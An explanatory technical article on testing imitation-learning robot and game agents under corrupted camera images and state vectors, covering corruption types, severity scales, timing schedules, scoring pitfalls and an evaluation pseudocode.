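# Robustness of imitation-learning agents to corrupted observations

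## What the agent observes and how it is tested

Imitation learning trains a computer agent, such as a game player or a robot arm, to reproduce what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. After training, the agent acts on its own. At each moment its sensors deliver an observation, which may be a camera image or a list of numbers such as joint angles and velocities (a state vector). The policy, usually a neural network, turns that observation into an action. In real use, lenses get dirty, exposure drifts, and readings go missing, so researchers corrupt an agent's observations on purpose and measure how much worse it performs.

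The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It treats the demonstrations as a long table, with an observation in one column and the expert's action in the other, and fits a network to predict the second from the first. For N recorded pairs of observation o and action a, where actions are continuous quantities such as motor commands, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Attacks On Modern Behavior Cloning Policies*, write the quantity that training minimises as

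L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(o_t) − a_t‖²

Here π_θ is the policy and θ its adjustable weights. The formula measures only the distance between the predicted action and the recorded one, and contains no goal or reward.

### A game player and a runner

In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023) used behavior cloning to train some agents that observe pixels and others that observe a state vector.

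The pixel agent plays Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. The expert it imitates was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), and the researchers recorded 100 of its games. Preprocessing shrinks each frame from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84 with three channels. Convolutional layers extract features, a recurrent layer carries information from earlier frames, and an output layer gives a probability to each possible joystick move. Because the agent chooses from a short list of moves, training penalises a low probability on the expert's move instead of a squared distance.

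HalfCheetah, the vector agent, is a simulated two-legged runner. It receives its joint angles and velocities as numbers, with no picture, and outputs motor commands between −1 and 1. A second reinforcement-learning expert supplied 100 recorded runs. The squared error above applies directly to this agent.

Losing one entry from a state vector can do more harm than losing a patch of sky from an image. A Seaquest frame holds 21,168 numbers, most of them largely redundant with their neighbours, while each entry in a state vector may be the only source for what it measures.

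### Prediction error and closed-loop performance

One way to test a cloned policy is to compare its predictions with the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations. The observations come from the recording, so a bad prediction doesn't change what the policy sees next. The other way is to run the policy in closed loop, meaning that its actions determine what it observes next. As Tumma and colleagues point out, nothing outside the policy corrects it in this setting.

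Suppose a robot's gripper stops a centimetre to the left of where the expert would have put it. The next image then shows the gripper in a position that appears in no demonstration. The network has no example to follow from there, so its next action is likely to be further off, which leaves the gripper in an even less familiar position. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this process and the standard remedy, DAgger, in which the policy acts, the expert gives the right actions for the states it reached, and the policy is retrained with those examples added to the training data. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that, without further assumptions, the lost reward can grow with the square of the task's length.

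A policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to its success on a real robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the two measures for four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using 25 held-out demonstrations and 930 attempts on the real robot. The policy with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this mismatch is an artefact, because Cowling scored some policies over 24 future steps and others over as many as 100, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 steps. Trained on 200 demonstrations, they had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%.

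Most of the gap came from arms that never moved. The policy with the lowest error failed this way in 96% of its attempts. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Holding still even lowers the error on recorded data slightly, since it is the correct action in the idle moment before the demonstrator starts. When Cowling cut those idle moments out of the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70, while the error on recorded data also rose slightly.

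These results come from one task on one arm in one laboratory, but they still give a good reason to test robustness in closed loop. The same policies started in 2 of 50 attempts under the room's ordinary light and in 16 of 50 under brighter light, a difference that could not have been found from recordings made under the training light.

### What counts as a corruption

A corruption is a function T applied to the sensor's observation o before it reaches the policy π, so the agent takes the action π(T(o)) instead of π(o). T might black out the middle of an image or add random noise to a joint angle. The tester chooses the strength of the corruption, called its severity, often on a scale from 1 to 5.

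Corrupting an observation does not directly change the environment. In *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a software benchmark for robustness tests, an "observation-disruptor" alters what the agent receives, the agent picks an action from the altered version, and the environment then applies that action to its true state. The corruption can therefore affect the environment only through the agent's action, but the damage can last. If one corrupted frame leads the agent to steer the submarine into an enemy, a clean next frame does not undo the collision.

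Gu and colleagues use a separate "environment-disruptor" for changes to the world, which can lengthen a simulated robot's torso or shift the table it works at. Adding a new object to the table is also a change to the world. When only the observation is corrupted, the true state is unchanged and the expert's action is still right, whereas a longer torso or a shifted table might require a different action.

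A moved camera is a borderline case. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, count it as a change in the observation mechanism, alongside noise and lower resolution. That is defensible, since the objects have not moved. But the new view shows surfaces that were not in the old image and cannot be computed from it. If a corruption is a function T applied to the observation, a moved camera must be grouped with changes to the world. Published results for "observation shifts" may therefore mix two rather different tests.

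Adversarial perturbations also sit between sensor and policy, and they can have exactly the same form as a corruption. What differs is how the tester picks them. Kalra and colleagues searched for a single pattern δ, added to every camera frame, that makes the policy's error on the demonstrations as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than a sixteenth of its range:

maximise the average of L(π(o + δ), a), subject to |δ| ≤ 0.0625 at every pixel

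The search uses the policy's gradients to adjust δ repeatedly in the direction that raises the error. On Lift, a simulated task in which an arm picks up a cube, this lowered the success rate of a diffusion policy (one that produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample) from 1.00 to 0.00. A comparison labelled "Random", presumably a pattern of similar size chosen without a search, left the success rate at 1.00. An adversarial score therefore estimates the worst case within a size limit, whereas a corruption score measures performance under a fault chosen without using the policy's weights. A good corruption score is therefore not evidence that the policy is safe against an attacker.

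### Timing

The same T can be a nuisance or a disaster depending on when it applies.

The simplest schedule corrupts every step and redraws the random part each time, as sensor noise does. An intermittent corruption applies at each step only with some probability p. Tumma and colleagues used p = 0.1, so their agents acted on clean observations about 90% of the time, which is a mild test for a network that remembers earlier frames. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports a harsher version, in which each observation was withheld with a probability from 0.35 to 0.70. Unlike noise, withholding leaves the controller with no new observation to act on. In that work, some policies held their position until the next observation arrived, while another continued with the actions it had already planned.

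A persistent corruption stays the same through an episode, like a scratch on the lens or a badly calibrated joint sensor. In their study of worst-case sensor errors, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish "sticky" deviations, which are fixed for all time steps, from ones that may vary with the history of the run. The distinction matters for any policy with memory because fresh noise, unlike a constant error, tends to average out over several frames.

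Then there are bursts, in which bad observations come in runs. The usual model has a good state and a bad state, with a probability g of passing from good to bad at each step and a probability r of passing back. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026), which applies the model to lost network packets, gives the two quantities a tester needs:

share of steps lost = g/(g + r), average length of a burst = 1/r

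If a burst of lost observations starts with probability g of about 0.022 at each step and ends with probability r = 0.2, the agent loses 10% of its observations in bursts that average five steps. If each observation is lost independently with probability p = 0.1, the agent also loses 10%, but in runs that average only 1.1 steps.

The same rate of data loss can do more harm when losses come in bursts than when they are independent. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), simulated agents navigated with the help of messages, 40% of which were lost. With redundant messages, agents reached 86.1% of their waypoints under independent losses but 68.3% under bursts, because a burst tends to remove both copies of a message. Without redundancy, they reached 55.0% and 58.3% respectively, a small difference for 30 episodes. The test dropped messages rather than camera frames, but a policy that relies on its last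 good observation has the same weakness. According to *MEMBOT* (2025), most earlier robustness work did not model outages that last over time.

The effect of a burst of corrupted observations also depends on the kind of fault. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, corrupted two consecutive observations out of every seven that a simulated robot arm used for planning. Blank frames cut the arm's success rate at moving a can from 1.00 to 0.51. Motion blur, or a camera frozen for the whole burst, lowered it by at most 0.08.

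A tester can also start the fault when a particular event occurs. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), the camera faults begin once the gripper has closed, and each faulty run has a matching clean one. This timing tests the policy while the robot is holding something it could drop, which a random schedule might miss.

### Scores

The clean score is a policy's average reward, or its success rate, with uncorrupted observations. Everything else compares the corrupted score with something.

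Subtracting the corrupted score from the clean score gives the drop in points, and dividing the corrupted score by the clean score gives the fraction retained. Wibowo and colleagues report the relative loss, which is one minus that fraction. One of their cases, taken from Robust Gymnasium, is a HalfCheetah runner trained by reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations cut its return from 5,751 to 901, a drop of 4,850 points with 16% retained.

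Wibowo and colleagues warn that a policy can lose a small fraction of its return and still score poorly. In their figures for a driving simulator in bad weather, a method called DrQ lost about 40% of its return, and another called SRM lost about 51%. But DrQ started with a much lower return and ended with 23, while SRM ended with 45.

Chance also affects the measured success rates, particularly on real robots, where the time each attempt takes limits how many can be run. Cowling puts the uncertainty of a success rate from ten attempts at about 15 percentage points either way. A drop in performance is the difference between two such rates, so its uncertainty is about 21 points when each rate comes from ten separate attempts.

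The expert-normalised score divides the policy's reward by the expert's reward under the same conditions. Tumma and colleagues use it to benchmark their cloned agents and to compare one network design with another. The catch is that the expert also receives corrupted observations, and it may cope badly. Suppose an expert falls from 1,000 to 400 under some corruption while the cloned policy falls from 900 to 440:

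| | Clean | Corrupted | Drop in points | Fraction retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Policy | 900 | 440 | 460 | 49% |
| Policy ÷ expert | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |

The policy has lost more than half its reward, yet its expert-normalised score has risen by a factor of about 1.22, because the policy retained 0.49 of its reward and the expert only 0.40 (0.49/0.40 ≈ 1.22). The normalised score rises whenever the expert loses a larger fraction of its reward than the imitator does.

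This happened with one of the Seaquest networks that Tumma and colleagues trained, a recurrent design called a CfC, which scored 0.97 on clean frames and 1.28 averaged over five corruptions. The fraction of its reward that it retained was therefore about 1.3 times as large as the expert's. We can't tell from the ratios alone whether the network retained 90% and the expert 68%, or 30% and 23%, and the two cases would lead to very different conclusions about the agent. When the demonstrator is a person steering a robot arm, there is usually no expert score under corruption to divide by, so researchers have to use plain success rates on clean and corrupted observations.

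## Cutout, brightness shifts, noise and blur on images

Tumma and colleagues corrupted their Seaquest player's frames in five ways. They cut out pixels from the centre of the frame, brightened it by adding a constant to every pixel, and darkened it by subtracting a constant. They also applied noise drawn from a uniform distribution and blurred the frame with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They do not give the size of the cutout, the constant, the noise or the blur, so it is hard to tell how severe the tests were.

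Most other work takes its corruptions from image recognition, where *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the standard. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training and testing image classifiers. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each is applied at five severities.

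None of the five Seaquest corruptions exactly matches any of ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions. ImageNet-C has no cutout or darkening. Its brightening is computed differently, its noise isn't drawn from a uniform distribution, and Gaussian blur appears only in a supplementary set.

Testing at all five severities is useful because the ranking of two policies can reverse as a corruption gets stronger. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang et al., 2026) applied ImageNet-C's protocol to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. It used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites. On the Spatial suite, the small VLA-Adapter beat OpenVLA-OFT, a model 14 times its size, 93.7% to 89.3% at severity 3, but lost 58.5% to 72.1% at severity 5.

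### The severity scale

These constants come from a copy of the ImageNet-C code in YAMLE, a machine-learning software library. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Corruption | What the number sets | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise | average count for a white pixel | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
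| Gaussian blur | spread σ, in pixels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Defocus blur | disc radius, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Motion blur | spread σ along a line, in pixels | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | factor on distance from the mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The code uses gentler settings for images up to 64 pixels wide and the values above for all wider images, so an 84 × 84 Atari frame gets settings meant for photographs 224 pixels wide. For Gaussian blur, a σ of 6 pixels is 2.7% of the photograph's width but 7.1% of the Atari frame's. A proportionally equal blur on the Atari frame would need a σ of 2.25 pixels. At the same severity, the defocus disc is 21 pixels across, a quarter of the Atari frame's width.

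Severity levels don't carry over between benchmarks either. LIBERO-Plus, a robustness benchmark built on LIBERO, has levels up to at least 7. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) lists its level 5 Gaussian blur as σ = 5, against 6 in ImageNet-C, and gives its level 5 glass blur the values that ImageNet-C uses at severity 4. The code can also differ under the same label. YAMLE's programmers rewrote motion blur to avoid a software dependency, and so did the makers of the widely used package imagecorruptions, according to *Corruption Benchmarking*, a manual page for the object-detection toolkit MMDetection. Published results should therefore include the parameter values as well as the level.

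### Cutout

Cutout overwrites a block of the image with a fill value v:

x′ = v inside the block, x′ = x outside it

The tester chooses the block's size, its position and v. The corruption imitates dirt on the lens or an object in front of the camera. A 28 × 28 block covers 784 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 frame, or 11%. In the extreme case, the block covers the whole frame. *Training a Resilient Q-network against Observational Interference* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2022) calls this a black-out and sets the entire observation to zero to imitate a sensor that has failed from overheating.

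Cutout erases whatever is under the block, and the missing content can't be recovered from that frame alone. The rest of the image is unchanged. The share of pixels covered is therefore a poor guide to the harm, since a block covering 11% of the frame may hide either open water or the submarine.

A central cutout mostly tests how much the task depends on the middle of the picture, because it hides that area in every frame. A 28 × 28 block placed at random wholly inside the frame covers the middle pixel in about 24% of frames and any given corner pixel in about 0.03%. If the block moves from frame to frame, a policy with memory may see the hidden part a moment later. A block that stays in place for the whole episode is closer to real dirt on a lens.

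Filling a cutout with black removes the same information as filling it with average grey, but a black square on a pale table also looks like a new object, with sharp edges that appear in no demonstration. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from the square itself rather than from the information it hides.

Covering part of the view can lower success rates a lot. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark for VLAs, includes an occlusion test at three severities. The success rate of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, fell from 57.0% at the first severity to 41.5% at the second and 20.5% at the third.

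### Brightening and darkening

The simple version adds a constant b to every pixel, then forces the result back into the legal range:

x′ = clip(x + b, 0, 1)

A positive b brightens the image and a negative b darkens it. With b = 0.1, every pixel value rises by 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file. This corruption simulates a change in daylight or exposure, though many cameras partly correct for these with automatic exposure.

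More light on a scene roughly multiplies what each pixel records, while adding a constant to every pixel better imitates stray light spreading over the whole sensor. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption is closer to multiplication. Its code converts the image to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue readings, and adds the constant only to value. For example, suppose a brownish pixel with red 0.4, green 0.2 and blue 0.1 is brightened by 0.2. Adding 0.2 to all three channels gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, a paler brown. The ImageNet-C method gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, which is the original colour multiplied by 1.5. A policy that finds objects by colour could therefore be robust to only one of these changes.

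Until clipping begins, the simple shift preserves all differences between pixels, and subtracting b would restore the image exactly. Clipping loses information: with b = 0.1, pixels at 0.93 and 0.98 both become 1, and the edge between them vanishes. At ImageNet-C's severity 5, where the constant is 0.5, every pixel whose value was above 0.5 ends up at the maximum. Darkening clips low values to 0 in the same way, so a frame with a black background loses little there when darkened but changes everywhere when brightened.

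Brightness shifts had little effect on GR00T N1.7 in *LIBERO-MOR*, with success rates of 62.0%, 66.5% and 61.0% at rising severities. *LIBERO-MOR* flags the rise from the first level to the second as a reversal. The rates are all multiples of 0.5 points, which suggests about 200 attempts at each level, so the 4.5-point rise could easily be chance.

### Noise

Additive noise gives each pixel its own random error ε:

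x′ = clip(x + ε, 0, 1)

For uniform noise, ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a. For Gaussian noise, it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of uniform noise is a/√3, so the two are equally strong when a is about 1.73σ. To match ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08), uniform noise needs a range of ±0.14. Gaussian noise has no fixed limit and occasionally produces a very large error.

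Hendrycks and Dietterich associate Gaussian noise with low light. Their shot noise imitates the variation caused by light arriving in discrete particles. For a pixel of brightness x, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the code draws a Poisson random count with mean λx and divides it by λ, the average count for a white pixel. The standard deviation of the result is √(x/λ), so bright pixels tend to get larger errors than dark ones. At severity 5, where λ = 3, the standard deviation for a mid-grey pixel is about 0.41.

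Impulse noise leaves most values alone and replaces the rest with an extreme:

x′ = 0 or 1 with probability p, x′ = x otherwise

Hendrycks and Dietterich trace impulse noise to bit errors, and their version corrupts each colour channel separately, which produces coloured specks. Dead pixels on a sensor look similar in a single frame but stay in the same place. A test that redraws the positions at every frame therefore imitates a bad data link more than a damaged sensor.

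A sensible noise level σ depends on the images. To avoid an arbitrary choice, Yang and colleagues set the noise variance equal to the variance of all their recorded observations.

Independent noise affects small objects most, because averaging over n pixels reduces the error to σ/√n. At severity 5, a single pixel is typically off by 0.38, while the mean over a 10 × 10 patch is off by about 0.04. A network that averages over neighbourhoods can therefore still find a large object of uniform colour, but it may miss a thin cable or a distant enemy a few pixels wide.

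### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

x′(i, j) = Σ K(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

The sum runs over offsets u and v, and the weights K, called the kernel, add up to 1. The types of blur differ in the shape of the kernel:

- Gaussian blur has a round kernel whose weights fall off smoothly, in proportion to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²).
- Defocus blur has a disc with roughly equal weights, which is how an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light.
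- Motion blur has weights along a line, as when the camera moves during an exposure. YAMLE's version picks the line's angle at random within a 90° range. Edges parallel to the movement stay sharp and edges across it smear.

ImageNet-C also has zoom blur, which averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, and glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels between two rounds of light smoothing.

Lee and colleagues ran two VLAs on LIBERO-10, the suite of long tasks, with five LIBERO-Plus corruptions at level 5. The corruption started between 30% and 70% of the way through the task and stayed on. The figures are success rates in percent, and each one measured under corruption comes from 200 episodes.

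| | Clean | Motion | Gaussian | Zoom | Glass | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 71.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 40.0 | 78.0 |

*SimpleMemVLA* (2026), which introduces another VLA, offers an explanation for part of this pattern. Motion and glass blur smear textures but leave the layout of the scene intact, and its policy still succeeded 87.8% of the time under motion blur and 85.7% under glass blur. Zoom blur shifts the apparent positions of objects, and strong Gaussian blur erases their outlines. Under zoom blur, Gaussian blur and fog, success was between 60% and 70% overall and between 39% and 47% at the highest severity.

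The explanation fits SmolVLA reasonably well, but GR00T N1.7 did worst under glass blur, which should be harmless if the explanation is right. So the effect of blur depends on the policy as well as on what the blur leaves visible, and a result for one type of blur is weak evidence about another.

### RobustVLA's versions

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method and gives formulas for six observation corruptions. In the formulas, o is an image with values from 0 to 255, and ∗ means averaging with a kernel.

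| Name | Formula | Setting | Nearest ImageNet-C severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | clip(o + ε, 0, 255) | σ = 70 | between 4 and 5 |
| Dead pixel | 0 or 255 with probability p | p = 0.1 | just above 3 (impulse noise) |
| Motion blur | o ∗ G | σ = 1, 5 × 5 kernel | 1 (Gaussian blur) |
| Colour jitter | S(C(B(o))), random brightness B, saturation C and sharpness S | factors up to 0.4 | none |
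| Rotation | o[R⁻¹(i, j)] | up to 20° either way | none |
| Shift | o[i − Δi, j − Δj] | up to 15% of the image size | none |

The last column puts the settings on a common scale and shows that their severity is very uneven. The noise is severe, with a standard deviation of 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale, while the blur is as weak as ImageNet-C's mildest. A policy that looks more robust to blur than to noise under these settings may look that way only because the blur is milder. The corruption called motion blur uses the round Gaussian kernel, so it has no direction and is much closer to slight defocus.

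### Why these are different families

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes across the whole frame to stripes one pixel wide. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it completes per pixel. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this decomposition to explain why robustness to one corruption often fails to carry over to another. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, in large areas of similar brightness. The families of corruption differ in which spatial frequencies they affect.

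A brightness shift changes only the zero-frequency component of an image, which is its average, as long as no pixel values are clipped.

Gaussian noise adds the same expected energy at every frequency. Since natural images have little energy at high frequencies, the noise obscures fine detail first and barely affects broad shapes.

Gaussian blur multiplies the pattern at frequency f by exp(−2π²σ²f²). This factor is 1 at f = 0, so the average brightness stays the same. With σ = 2 pixels, stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 95% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 0.7%. If the narrower stripes originally varied by 100 grey levels, they would vary by less than one after blurring, and rounding to whole levels could erase them.

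Noise adds false fine detail to an image and blur removes real fine detail, so a network that relies on broad shapes should handle both better. Yin and colleagues tested this in image classifiers by filtering out all but the low frequencies before images reached the network. Accuracy rose on noisy and blurred images and fell on images with fog or reduced contrast. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) makes the same division, classing fog, haze and contrast as low-frequency corruptions.

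It is hard to tell from an image which frequencies a network uses. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on images reduced to blobs of colour, and these still got more than 30% of ImageNet right. Other classifiers reached 50% from high-frequency detail that people can hardly see. A mild blur that a person would hardly notice could therefore remove detail that a network depends on.

Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. When Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on images containing random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy under the most severe real fog corruption fell from 74% to 46%. Two corruptions can have the same average spectrum and still look very different, because the spectrum leaves out how the patterns line up to form clouds or edges. Cutout fits a frequency-based explanation worst, because its missing block alters low frequencies, its sharp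 borders add high ones, and the block's position matters most.

### Choices that change the result

Two teams using the same formula and constant can still run very different tests, partly because one may corrupt the image before resizing and the other after. If the software shrinks Seaquest's 210 × 160 frames to 84 × 84 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 4.8 old ones, and the standard deviation of independent noise falls by a factor of about 2.2. Noise added before resizing at severity 5 (σ = 0.38) then reaches the policy at about 0.17, roughly severity 3. A blur with σ = 2 pixels likewise shrinks to about one pixel. A constant brightness shift is unchanged, apart from clipping.

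Corrupting the raw frame is more faithful to a real sensor, whose noise arises before any resizing, but corrupting the resized frame gives the tester direct control over what the policy receives. The order is easy to get wrong. The release notes for TensorFlow's version of ImageNet-C, for example, list a fix to the order of cropping and resizing.

Many vision networks also require normalised pixels. For the red channel, the usual software subtracts 0.485 and divides by 0.229, the mean and standard deviation of red in ImageNet. A brightness shift of 0.1 before this step becomes a shift of 0.44 standard deviations after it. Adding 0.1 after normalisation changes the original pixel by under 6 grey levels, compared with 25.5 if it is added before. The order also affects cutout, because a fill value of 0 is black before normalisation and medium grey after it.

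Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their noise protocol in unusual detail in *AVL-JEPA*. They added noise to the image on the 0-to-255 scale before normalisation, drew it independently for every pixel, and fixed the random seed. Their agents plan with a learned world model instead of imitating an expert, but the protocol would suit imitation-learning agents too. On PushT, a simulated pushing task, noise with σ = 0.10 cut their baseline's success rate from 96.0% to 15.3%. This noise is weaker than ImageNet-C's severity 2. It would have been less than a quarter as strong if they had added it with the same σ after normalisation.

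Clipping also reduces the contrast of noisy images. Black pixels can't go below 0, so noise can only brighten them, and it can only darken white ones. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, black pixels rise by 0.15 on average, or 39 grey levels, and white pixels fall by as much. Leaving out the clipping can be worse. If the software stores pixels as 8-bit integers, which can't exceed 255, then 250 + 25 wraps round to 19, and brightening an image turns its brightest parts almost black.

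Many robots have more than one camera, typically one that watches the scene and one on the wrist. LIBERO-Plus corrupts only the scene view. Lee and colleagues corrupted both, arguing that a change such as failing light affects every camera. A policy that does well when only one view is corrupted may be relying on the clean one. But a smeared lens affects only one camera, so the right choice depends on what the test is meant to imitate. Testers face the same choice with policies that receive a picture of the goal, and Qiao and colleagues kept that picture clean.

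Then there is the frame stack. Many Atari agents receive the last few frames together, so that they can see movement. Yang and colleagues write an intermittent corruption as

x′_t = i_t · I(x_t) + (1 − i_t) · x_t

where I is the corruption and the switch i_t is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They draw the switch once per frame and build the stack from the results. With p = 0.1 and four frames, the share of stacks with at least one corrupted frame is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Most of these have exactly one bad frame and three good ones. If the tester draws once per stack instead, only 10% of the agent's inputs are corrupted, but all four frames in them are bad. Both tests could appear in a paper as "p = 0.1".

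The noise pattern can similarly be separate for each frame or shared by all four. Separate patterns imitate sensor noise better, but they make it harder to judge speed from the difference between successive frames. That difference then has an error of √2 · σ, or 0.25 at severity 3, whereas shared noise cancels except where clipping has cut it off. Averaging four frames of a still scene, however, halves the error only if the patterns are separate.

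Randomness also makes results hard to repeat. According to ImageNet-C's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, using its saved images is strongly preferred to computing the corruptions afresh, so that everyone tests on identical inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved those images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images are also slightly compressed.

Closed-loop tests can't use saved corrupted images, because each frame depends on the agent's earlier actions. The tester has to compute the corruption during the run and fix the seed of the random generator. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable in a simulator, but two policies will still receive different observations once their actions differ. The corruption should also have its own generator. If it shares one with the simulator, switching on the noise also changes the simulator's random events, and the clean and corrupted runs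 no longer start from the same situation.

### The whole procedure

The pseudocode below tests a policy that takes four stacked frames. It corrupts each frame after resizing and before normalisation.

```
function prepare(raw, p, severity, rng):
    x = resize(raw, 84, 84) / 255        # values from 0 to 1
    if rng.uniform(0, 1) < p:            # one draw per frame
        x = corrupt(x, severity, rng)    # cutout, shift, noise or blur
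        x = clip(x, 0, 1)
    return (x - mean) / std              # same constants as in training

function evaluate(policy, p, severity):
    for k = 1 to number_of_episodes:
        rng = new_generator(seed + k)    # separate from the simulator's
        raw = simulator.reset(k)         # same start for every p
        stack = 4 copies of prepare(raw, p, severity, rng)
        total = 0
        while episode is running:
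            action = policy(stack)
            raw, reward = simulator.step(action)
            total = total + reward
            drop the oldest frame from stack
            add prepare(raw, p, severity, rng) to stack
        record total
    return average of recorded totals
```

Calling `evaluate` with p = 0 gives the clean score from the same starting situations, and p = 1 corrupts every frame. For a persistent corruption, such as dirt on the lens, the tester would choose the block's position once, just after the reset, and pass it to every call of `prepare`. With two cameras, the tester calls `prepare` once for each camera and must decide whether both should share the draw that switches the corruption on.

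## Noise, dropout and offset on state vectors

HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, observes a vector of 17 numbers. Tumma and colleagues corrupted it by adding random noise, masking some of the entries (dropout), or shifting the whole vector by a constant (offset). As with their image corruptions, they do not report the strengths they used. The omission matters more here because the entries of a state vector have different units. A shift of 0.1 is about six degrees for an angle in radians, ten centimetres for a height in metres, and negligible for the speed of a fast joint.

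### The three formulas

In the formulas, x_i is the correct value of entry i and x′_i is the value that the policy receives.

Noise adds a fresh random error to each entry at each step:

x′_i = x_i + σ_i ε_i

Each ε_i comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so σ_i sets the typical size of the error. Guo and colleagues attribute Gaussian errors to small vibrations and heat in the electronics, though they added noise to a robot's actions rather than its observations.

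Position estimates from a camera tracker jitter too, but there an error often carries over from one reading to the next. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, tested simulated robot arms with noise of this kind, in which successive errors have a correlation of 0.78:

e_t = 0.78 e_(t−1) + 0.63 σ ε_t

The factor 0.63 keeps the standard deviation of e at σ. At 20 readings per second, the error fades over about 0.2 seconds. Averaging therefore helps a policy with memory much less than it would if the errors were independent, because averaging a long run of n readings reduces the error only about as much as averaging n/8 independent ones.

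Dropout replaces the readings of some sensors with a fill value f:

x′_i = f_i if sensor i has failed, x′_i = x_i otherwise

The usual causes are a loose cable or a lost message, and the usual fill value is zero. (The word also names a training technique that switches off random units inside a neural network, which is a different thing.)

Two tests with the same dropout probability can differ greatly. Tumma and colleagues applied a probability of 0.1 to the whole observation. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) drops each entry independently. With 17 entries and a probability of 0.1 for each, only 17% of observations (0.9¹⁷) would be complete.

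Offset adds a bias b to each entry:

x′_i = x_i + b_i

This is the formula for a calibration error, such as a joint sensor whose zero point is two degrees off.

### One offset or many

Tumma and colleagues add the same constant, positive or negative with equal probability, to every entry. Sensors that share a reference voltage might drift together like this, but a separate bias for each sensor is usually more realistic because a badly zeroed knee sensor doesn't affect the ankle sensor.

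The noise model in Isaac Lab, a widely used package for training robots in simulation, once drew a single bias for all entries. A contributor, ozhanozen (2025), added a setting that switches between this method and a separate bias for each entry. According to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg*, the software now draws separate biases by default, and redraws them whenever the noise model resets.

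Adding the same offset to every entry of the state vector can make a policy look more or less robust than it is. Suppose that, near the current state, the action changes by w_i per unit change in entry i. A shared offset c then changes the action by c·Σw_i, while offsets of the same size with independent random signs typically change it by c·√(Σw_i²). For weights of 2, −1 and −1, the shared offset has no effect, while separate offsets typically change the action by 2.4c. For three weights of 1, the shared offset changes the action by 3c and separate offsets typically change it by 1.7c. With 17 entries, a shared offset produces only two of the 131,072 possible sign patterns, so testing with it covers very few of the possible errors.

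Tumma and colleagues' offset also differs from a calibration error, which shifts every reading by the same amount. They applied the offset intermittently, and if they redrew its sign each time, as their description suggests, the shift usually lasted a single step and averaged out to zero.

A more realistic test combines a lasting bias with fresh noise:

x′_(i,t) = x_(i,t) + b_i + σ_i ε_(i,t)

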